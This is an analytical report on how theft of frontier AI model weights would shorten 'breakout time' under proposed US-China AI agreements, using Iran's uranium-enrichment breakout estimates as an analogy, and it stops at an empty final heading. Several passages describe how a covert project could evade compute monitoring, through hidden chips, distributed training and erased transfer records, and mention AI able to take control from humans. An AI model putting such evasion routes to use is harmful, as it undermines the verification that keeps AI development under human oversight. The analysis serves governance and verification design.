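# Breakout Time Under AI Agreements When Frontier Weights Can Be Stolen

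## What an AI agreement limits and what a stolen model is

Breakout time is the time a party to an arms agreement would need, after deciding to cheat, to reach what the agreement forbids. Diplomats made the term familiar in the nuclear talks with Iran, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Research groups have since proposed agreements that would cap the capability of AI systems, and anyone weighing such an agreement has to ask how long a government would need to build an AI above the cap.

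Theft makes that harder to answer. The best AI that an agreement permits is stored as a computer file. Whoever copies the file has the same AI as its owner and can start developing the forbidden one from it. The original file stays in place, so the owner won't find anything missing, as they would if uranium were stolen.

### Training, weights and computation

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Developers set the weights through training. They start with random values, then run text or other data through the model, measure the error in its output, and shift every weight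 slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat the steps after the first an enormous number of times. Training usually has two stages: a long pretraining on general data, then a shorter post-training that teaches the model to follow instructions, write software or work through problems in steps. Running the finished model, with its weights fixed, is called inference.

Training and inference both use computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, cite about 4×10^24 FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP each, the first of them GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal.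 Runs of this size need thousands of specialised chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

A FLOP count measures the effort that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Better training methods and better data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. This is algorithmic efficiency, and multiplying it by the physical computation gives effective compute:

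effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

If the efficiency is 1 on the day an agreement begins and researchers then find methods that need only a quarter of the computation, the efficiency rises to 4. A run of 1.25×10^25 FLOP then produces a model that used to take 5×10^25 FLOP, and both runs have an effective compute of 5×10^25 FLOP.

An agreement's ceiling is the highest AI capability, or the largest training run, that it permits. Inspectors can check a limit on training runs by watching chips, but the capability achievable under such a limit rises as methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen under their own limit. They write that by the time an agreement took effect, models trained at the permitted scale could be much more capable than models of that scale today. They would therefore restrict research into algorithms as well as the size of training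 runs.

### What a thief gets

Training is expensive because developers have to search for the right values of the weights. Once found, these values are ordinary data. A copy gives the same outputs as the original, and the person who makes it pays for none of the chips, electricity or failed attempts that the search required.

The file is also small relative to what it cost to produce. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer in about four and a half hours (calculated for this report).

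A thief still needs chips to run the model. Running a single copy takes far fewer than the developer used for training, but running thousands at once takes a great many. With modest further training, the thief can also remove the refusals the developer built in or add skills the developer left out. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit on post-training, the kind of training used to make such changes.

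Stolen weights do not come with the developer's training data, training code, or the staff who know which experiments failed. A stolen model is a finished product, and having it is not enough by itself to make a better one. The thief's head start is the computation and time saved by starting from the stolen model. This head start grows if the model is good enough at AI research to supply some of the missing expertise.

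Weight theft differs from distillation, though news reports sometimes conflate the two. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The developer never holds the original weights, has to pay for a training run, and ends up with an imitation that may be weaker. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation "groundless". Even if it is true, it concerns the copying of outputs and is not evidence that anyone has taken a frontier model's weights.

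### Two proposed agreements

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Existing AI would stay in use, but member states would move their larger clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, track new chips from the factory onward, and keep training runs under a fixed limit.

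The draft limits new training runs to 10^24 FLOP, well below the compute developers had already used to train their best models by 2025. If those older models remain in service, the most valuable weights to steal are those of a model that nobody could lawfully train again.

The MIRI halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". Members would hold a review conference every three years, and a state could leave on twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

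AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, is a different sort of document. It is a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and its authors present it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario the United States and China conclude an agreement in 2029. They put the supply of new chips under joint control, trace the existing ones, and gather nearly all of them in data centres that each side can audit. Companies go on training better models under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. In 2035, with AI at about the level of the most able humans, the governments stop raising it. The pause lasts until 2040, while researchers use the permitted AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. (Semafor gave the length of the pause as "a couple of years", which does not fit these dates.)

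The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives three reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) for not asking for longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and he points to New START, which expired in 2026. Each side may also be using chips it has hidden. Finally, as chips and algorithms improve, a training run that now fills a data centre the size of a small city may one day fit on a university's hardware, where no inspector would find it.

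In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader challenged the last of these points, arguing that limits on large data centres would fail because researchers would eventually publish a far more efficient learning algorithm. Another replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. They disagree about whether an agreement that has fixed the amount of physical compute can also hold down algorithmic efficiency, the other factor in effective compute.

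The two plans differ mainly in how long a stolen model stays valuable to the thief. Under the MIRI draft, the best permitted model could stay the same for decades. Under Plan A, permitted models improve until 2035, so a copy stolen in 2031 is out of date by 2034, but a copy stolen in 2035 still matches the best permitted model in 2039. A frozen frontier is a period in which the best permitted model does not change.

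Governments have agreed on much less than either plan. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The dialogue covers the testing of advanced models and carries no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A round was due in November, but by the middle of that month the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects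 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails for AI safety. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would continue. The Reuters story that reported his remarks says the leaders will next meet in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these understandings, as reported, caps the capability of a model or the size of a training run.

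### Three ways to break out

For AI, breakout time is how long a party takes to get the forbidden capability after deciding to cheat. The forbidden capability is whatever level of AI the agreement's drafters treat as completed breakout. Breakout time depends a great deal on who is breaking out.

A state that quits openly can use every chip on its territory, and it has no need to steal a model if one of its own companies keeps a copy of the best permitted one. Its breakout may be fast, but it is visible to everyone in advance. The twelve-month notice period in the MIRI draft is meant to make use of this warning. During that time, the other members may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and the departing state has to cooperate. However, a determined government could ignore the notice period and switch on its chips the same day.

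A state that stays in the agreement and cheats in secret has only the chips it can hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander reports its calculation that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. That breakout time is reassuring for a five-year pause, but Alexander describes a hidden project that trains its own AI. A project that starts with a stolen copy of the best permitted model needs less time, and whether the pause is still safe depends on how much less.

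The last case is an outsider, a state that never signed the agreement. It breaks no promise, so its breakout time is counted from when it decides to build the forbidden capability. Outsiders are usually behind. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped and did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Stealing the best permitted model replaces the years of catching up with the time the theft takes. The outsider must still develop the forbidden capability from there, with its own chips and researchers.

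The date of the theft matters whether the thief is secretly cheating on the agreement or is outside it. If the thief steals the weights after deciding to break out, the time the theft takes counts toward breakout time. A government might instead steal the weights early, as a precaution, and leave them unused for years. Its breakout time is then shorter from the day of the theft, and the other parties may not know.

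### The running example

The calculations in this reference use one invented case. Its figures are round numbers chosen for convenience and do not describe any real state or company.

- The best permitted model, or ceiling model, took 5×10^25 FLOP to train. That is roughly 12 times the figure for DeepSeek-R1 and 50 times the MIRI draft's limit on new runs.
- The ceiling stays where it is for five years, as long as the pause in Plan A.
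- Five organisations keep a copy of the model's weights. They are its holders.
- A covert project, meaning a hidden AI programme run by a cheating member or by a state outside the agreement, has 10,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI puts the 2025 price of 16 at roughly $500,000, so the project's chips would cost in the region of $300 million.
- The leading research programme, included for comparison, has one million H100-equivalents, a hundred times as many as the covert project.

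By a first calculation made for this reference, the covert project would need about 145 days to train the ceiling model from scratch, if it already knew exactly how. The leading programme would need about a day and a half. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and the calculation assumes that a training run achieves 40% of that, which gives the covert project 4×10^18 FLOP per second. Both times cover a single successful run and leave out the experiments developers need to learn how to set one up.

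## How breakout time was calculated for Iran

The estimate that the covert project would need 145 days to retrain the ceiling model comes from dividing the work required by the speed of the chips. Analysts estimated Iran's breakout time the same way, with centrifuges in place of chips. Their method also covers a case similar to weight theft, in which a government starts with uranium that is already most of the way to weapons grade.

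### The method

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to less than 5% for power reactors and about 90% for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the uranium-238. A single centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so engineers connect them in groups called cascades, often of more than 150 machines.

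The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. This comes to about 28 kg of uranium at 90%, as the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide written in 2015 at Harvard, explains. An analyst works out how much separation is needed to make the 28 kg, allowing for any enriched uranium that Iran already has, and divides by what its centrifuges can do in a year:

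breakout time = separative work still to do ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

Shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated Iran's breakout time in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, its first model, and the latest version of the IR-1 produced about 1 SWU a year. At that rate, Iran would need six to seven months. If it started instead from its several tons of uranium hexafluoride already enriched to 3.5%, it could finish in three months.

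### Separative work

An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams, the enriched product and a depleted remainder called the tails. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and xF, xP and xW the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The separative work is

S = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. S is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered. Enrichment conserves both uranium-235 and total uranium, so F = P(xP − xW) / (xF − xW) and W = F − P. S is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU, as an MIT lecture note on enrichment explains.

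Take 1 kg at 90%, made from natural uranium (0.711%) with tails of 0.3%. The plant needs 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The three values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.7713 and V(0.00711) = 4.8689, so

S = 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.7713 − 218.25 × 4.8689 ≈ 193 SWU

The table repeats the calculation for uranium feed already enriched to 3.67%, the highest level the 2015 deal allowed, and to 60%, the highest level Iran later stockpiled. All figures are for 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% and were calculated for this report.

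| Feed | Tails | Feed needed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Work if tails are 0.3% (SWU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 218 | 193 | 193 |
| 3.67% | 0.711% | 30.2 | 52.4 | 69.0 |
| 60% | 3.67% | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

The operator chooses the tails figure. Leaving more uranium-235 in the tails saves work but uses more feed. In the second row, the operator stops once the tails are down to natural uranium, which is cheap and can go back to the start of the process. In the third row, the tails are at 3.67% and can rejoin the low-enriched stock. Both choices suit a government that has plenty of material but little time. If it instead ran the tails down to 0.3%, the work would rise by roughly a third from 3.67% feed and by two-fifths from 60% feed. Either way, the work is a small fraction of the 193 SWU needed from natural uranium.

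### What the 2015 deal limited

In July 2015 Iran concluded an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. American negotiators had been told to seek a breakout time of one year, lasting a decade or more (Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020)). At the time, the Belfer Center estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, assuming Iran used all of its about 19,500 installed centrifuges and its stock of low-enriched uranium. Heinonen estimated four to six weeks for nearly the same centrifuges, so the starting point was uncertain by a factor of two.

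The text of the deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015), limits each quantity in the calculation. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, all at its Natanz plant. For fifteen years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67%, hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or enrich any uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

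These limits do produce a breakout time of about a year. The permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium, and making 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one bomb, requires about 845 kg at 3.67%. Iran could therefore make about a quarter of the 28 kg from its stock and would have to make the rest from natural uranium. Together, these would take about 4,460 SWU. If an IR-1 produces between 0.8 and 1 SWU a year, 5,060 of them would need between ten and a half and thirteen months (calculated for this report), compared with the official estimate of twelve.

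Some independent experts thought that Iran could cut a few months from its breakout time by improving its centrifuges or reinstalling the ones it had removed. The deal left the removed centrifuges in storage at Natanz, along with their pipes and electronics, and a separate Belfer Center brief found it plausible that Iran could get them all running again in 45 days.

The limits also had end dates, and the first were due to expire in January 2026. After year ten, Iran could start replacing its IR-1s with models that the Belfer Center expected to be three to five times as powerful. The guide's contributors expected breakout time to shorten from year 11 but disagreed about how much. Some thought it would return to two to three months by year 15, and others thought it could fall to a few weeks. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* is more optimistic about years 11 to 13, when it says limits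 on the new machines would keep total capacity level.

If enrichment capacity quadruples by year 15 while the stock stays at 300 kg, breakout time drops to about three months (calculated for this report), which fits the longer of the two estimates. After year 15 the limits on stock and enrichment level would end too, and the time could fall to days. Breakout time would also shrink under an AI agreement that caps the number of chips while algorithms improve.

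### Whether a stock speeds up the rest

A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time because much less enrichment work remains. It does not make the centrifuges work faster. A plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year does that much whatever goes into it.

Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, published estimates after the 2025 strikes that separate the effect of the feed from the effect of the plant's capacity. The estimates assume a secret plant with 3,132 advanced centrifuges, producing about 39 SWU a day, that makes fuel for five bombs. Only the feed differs between cases. The job takes 19,464 SWU and 496 days from natural uranium, 5,987 SWU and 153 days from uranium enriched to 5%, and 560 SWU and 15 days from uranium enriched to 60%. Iran Watch assumes tails of 0.3% throughout and cautiously treats "60%" material as 54%. Even with that caution, 97% of the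 enrichment work has already been done when the plant starts with 60% material.

By the table's figures, enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes about 73% of the work needed to reach 90%, or 64% with tails of 0.3%. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, told The Jerusalem Post in July 2026 that it was about 70%. Enriching to 60% takes about 98% of the work. The early steps take so much work because the centrifuges have to process all the uranium-238 along with the uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235, while uranium at 60% contains less than 1 kg.

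A larger stock of low-enriched uranium can also make up for having fewer centrifuges. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated that to break out in four weeks, Iran would need about 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges if it started with 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, but about 30,000 if it started with 1,800 kg.

This is the closest nuclear analogue to a stolen model. The theft saves the covert project the 145 days it would take to retrain the ceiling model, without adding any chips. An inspector who counts only the project's chips would therefore overestimate its breakout time, just as one who counted only Iran's centrifuges would have overestimated Iran's.

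### What the estimate left out

The one-year figure assumed that Iran would make its bomb material at plants inspectors were already watching. American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use hidden plants, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the breakout concept "does not accurately measure" Iran's nuclear weapons capability. To work entirely in secret, Iran would have needed a hidden supply of uranium, a plant to turn it into gas, an enrichment plant and a metal workshop. The Belfer Center judged this very unlikely to succeed as long as Western intelligence agencies kept watching.

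A mixed route is easier. Heinonen describes Iran making low-enriched uranium openly and then finishing the enrichment at a small secret plant. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, estimates that such a plant, with 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges, could produce enough uranium for a bomb in 3.1 months. Starting from low-enriched uranium saves time and also makes the secret plant easier to hide, because the plant can be smaller.

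Iran would also have to turn the weapons-grade uranium from gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, build the explosives that compress it, and fit the device to a missile. When the deal was concluded, US intelligence thought these steps would take about a year. Iran could do most of them while it was still enriching, so the whole project would also have taken about a year. Once the enrichment time fell to a week, work on the weapon took up nearly all of the remaining time. Estimates of how long that work would take vary widely. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said "several months" in 2023, without giving his assumptions. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the time to a bomb at about two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

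Critics also attacked the choice of one bomb as the threshold. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that having enough material for a single bomb is not a meaningful threshold. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, agreed that Iran was unlikely to risk war for one untested device. The same centrifuges would need longer to produce enough material for several bombs. The figure stayed in use because it had practical value. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it gave the negotiators a framework and helped in "selling it politically".

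### How the estimate moved from 2018 to 2026

Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put breakout time at about twelve months. Iran then began to exceed the limits one at a time. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5% and was running several hundred advanced centrifuges as well as its IR-1s. Estimates of breakout time had fallen to between three and six months.

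Enrichment to 60% cut Iran's breakout time to days. In March 2022 a State Department official said that Iran might need as little as a week. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated in 2023 that Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in 12 days with 40 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and three or four advanced cascades, as reported in The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the time at "probably less than one week".

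By then, returning to the deal would not have restored the old margin. State Department officials said that breakout time would still have been less than a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and would keep that knowledge. Iran could also have a short breakout time without building a bomb. It spent about three years within a week or so of having enough uranium for one, and in 2025 US intelligence still stated publicly that it was not building a nuclear weapon.

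Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three known plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* recorded estimates of the delay ranging from months (the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi) to one to two years (the Pentagon) and many years (Israel). Sources told the Miami Herald that US intelligence had raised its estimate of the time Iran would need for a complete bomb, not just the uranium, from 3–6 months to 9–12 months.

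The two countries struck Iran again in February 2026. In March the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. On 13 November the IAEA told its members that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Since June 2025 the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing began, or whether the plant holds nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

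As of late 2026, there is no reliable estimate of Iran's breakout time. The formula still holds, but nobody outside the country knows how many working centrifuges Iran has or how much of its enriched uranium it can reach. Iran's foreign minister says that the uranium is under rubble and that there is no plan to recover it. Iran Watch notes that inspectors have not monitored centrifuge production since early 2021. If Iran secretly made 10% more machines than it installed after that date, it would have about 1,300 spare advanced centrifuges. Iran Watch's estimates for a small arsenal range from less than a month, if Iran can recover most of the material and some centrifuges, to several years, if it can recover little or none. These estimates count from when a secret plant is ready to run.

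### Where the analogy fails

Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb uses up about 43 kg of 60% material, so Iran's 440.9 kg is enough for about ten bombs, which is also Grossi's figure. A thief can run a stolen model on all the chips it has, give copies to other governments, and still have the model. The 2015 deal lengthened breakout time partly by making Iran sell or dilute almost all of its enriched uranium, nearly 12 tons, and inspectors could weigh what remained. That remedy would not work for a stolen model, because inspectors would have no comparable way to establish that a thief who agreed to delete it had kept no copy.

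IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month, so they would notice if 43 kg were stolen from the inventory. Uranium also leaves physical traces. In 2003, inspectors still found enriched particles in an Iranian centrifuge workshop after Iran had more than six months to clean it. Copying model weights leaves at most a record of the transfer, and a thief able to take the weights may also be able to avoid or erase that record.

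A stock of uranium also does not improve the centrifuges that enrich it, whereas a stolen model may help its new owner develop a more capable one. The speed of the work then depends on the model that was stolen, so dividing the remaining work by a fixed rate no longer gives the right breakout time.

Finally, analysts of Iran knew how much work remained. Physics determines the separative work needed to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%, and several countries had already built bombs from 90% enriched uranium. Nobody has a value function for AI, or has built the AI that an agreement would forbid. The stolen weights represent at most half of the work if the forbidden AI needs twice the effective compute of the ceiling model in the running example, and at most 1% if it needs a hundred times as much. In the second case, the thief is further from its goal than Iran was with natural uranium and 5,060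 old centrifuges.

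## Choosing the forbidden capability and the target breakout time

A breakout estimate needs a starting point, the AI a party has when it decides to cheat, and an endpoint, the AI that counts as completed breakout. Analysts of Iran could take both from physics and inspectors' records. The drafters of an AI agreement have to choose the endpoint, and the estimate depends heavily on their choice. By this report's calculations, the covert project in the running example would need just under three days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, and about 145 days to train a model that matches the ceiling model. If the project starts with a stolen copy of the ceiling model, it has already matched it.

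### Four finish lines

| Finish line | Could inspectors observe it? | Has a thief crossed it on the day of the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above a set size | Yes at declared sites, with difficulty at hidden ones | No |
| A match for the best permitted model | Only by finding the copy or the chips running it | Yes |
| AI that can do AI research unaided | Poorly, even at a cooperative developer | Depends on the ceiling |
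| A lead large enough to use against rivals | Probably not until someone uses it | Not over the holders |

Inspectors at a declared data centre can check compliance with a training limit during the run. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Hidden chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the covert project. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

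A thief can steal a model without crossing this line, because copying a file is not training. Crossing it also doesn't prove that the resulting model is dangerous. The MIRI draft addresses the second problem by having the other members presume that any unauthorised development a state allows above the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

**Matching the frontier.** This is the right capability to forbid if the best permitted model is itself dangerous, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Breakout time is then the time the theft takes, and a limit on training does not lengthen it. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before models become this dangerous. They argue that once an AI can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures.

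**Automated research.** An AI that can do AI research unaided could replace the expert staff that a thief lacks. Because AI takes over research gradually, drafters would need to specify how much automation counts. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a modelling study, sets the threshold at AI that can replace each of a company's human researchers with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast as a person.

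Inspectors would struggle to tell when a developer had reached that bar. METR, an independent evaluator, had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research is done by AI and to let outside evaluators check. That would help with declared developers, but a covert project would report nothing.

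Whether a thief has already crossed this line depends on where the ceiling is. The MIRI draft is meant to stop AI before it can automate AI research, so a thief would still be short of the line. Plan A stops raising the ceiling at about the level of the most able humans, and a model that good may already be able to do the research. The remaining distance could also be shorter than it looks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

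Governments may care most about a **usable lead** over rivals. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes superintelligence as technology that could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage" over China. Stealing the weights only brings a thief level with their holders, but while the frontier is frozen, any further progress puts the thief ahead. How far ahead it must be depends on its rivals' weapons and defences, so even an inspector with full access to the thief's model could not determine whether the lead was usable by testing the model.

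Automated research is the most useful endpoint for estimating breakout time. It comes before a usable lead, and progress beyond it may be too fast for anyone to intervene. A limit on training runs works better as an alarm, because inspectors can establish that someone has broken it without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. Their draft sets three limits on training, shown here with this report's calculations of how long the covert project would need to reach each.

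| Threshold | Rule | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it | 2.9 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training run may exceed it | 7 hours |
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the 3×10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues expect models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and want a buffer against better algorithms. Existing laws set much higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk from 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

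The post-training limit exists because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the limit would still apply if the model were stolen. In the running example, 10^23 FLOP is 0.2% of the computation that went into the ceiling model.

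For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and use only approved techniques. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing before the run starts. A run of this size would take 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to start one by accident. Models trained at this scale have so far seemed innocuous. Monitoring them would also show the inspectors how far algorithms had improved despite the restrictions on research.

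The draft also requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Few individuals own that many chips, and under favourable assumptions 16 of them would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A government could still try to split a large run among thousands of small clusters connected over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. By its estimate, this limit nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and multiplies the number of sites it needs by five.

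MIRI presents all these numbers as best guesses, as it did in an earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the training and cluster limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

MIRI's reasons concern how capable a model of a given size is likely to be and what inspectors can find. They don't include a calculation of how long a cheat would take to get from a permitted model to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that existing chips make that time too short. They prefer to keep the chips in use and rely on verification and enforcement, although scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time to a decade or more.

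### Setting the ceiling by breakout time

A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, instead calls for first deciding how much breakout time the world needs and then setting the ceiling low enough to provide it. It is modeled on the Iran deal, which aimed for a breakout time of one year.

Other ways to define a pause include freezing every company where it is, letting the laggards catch up with the leader, banning a particular dangerous capability, and capping chips and training runs. The objection to all of them is that AI models help build their successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous AI should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might be harmless in itself and still let a cheater finish building the dangerous AI before anyone noticed.

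Under the proposal, a skilled team with ample resources, starting from the best permitted AI, should need at least a set time to reach "gravely dangerous" capabilities. These include an AI's ability to take control from humans by itself and its ability to let individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. The target is two to three years, at the very least, to reach fully autonomous self-improvement, the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons, or both.

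The author sets a target breakout time of three years but requires only one. Institutions react slowly, and many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The other two years are a margin for error, since AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

Both of those cases involve an estimate that is three times too long. By this report's calculation, the same error at the lower end of the target would turn two years into eight months, which is less than the one-year minimum. A two-year target keeps the actual breakout time from falling below the minimum only if the estimate is at most double the true value. The figures are one person's judgments, and the author admits that the choice of one year is somewhat arbitrary and offers no data on how wrong such estimates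 tend to be.

The governing body could raise or lower the ceiling. Suppose the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The governing body should then strongly consider deleting Model 8 and moving the ceiling back to Model 7. If someone instead releases an open model above the ceiling, the body should reduce the number of chips that any one organisation may hold.

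In September 2026, the author thought full self-improvement was one to two years away at the current rate of progress. That is shorter than the target breakout time, and the author's instinct was to get rid of some of the strongest existing models. However, the two periods are not directly comparable, because companies achieve the current rate with far more chips than a covert project could hide.

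### Whether anyone could apply it

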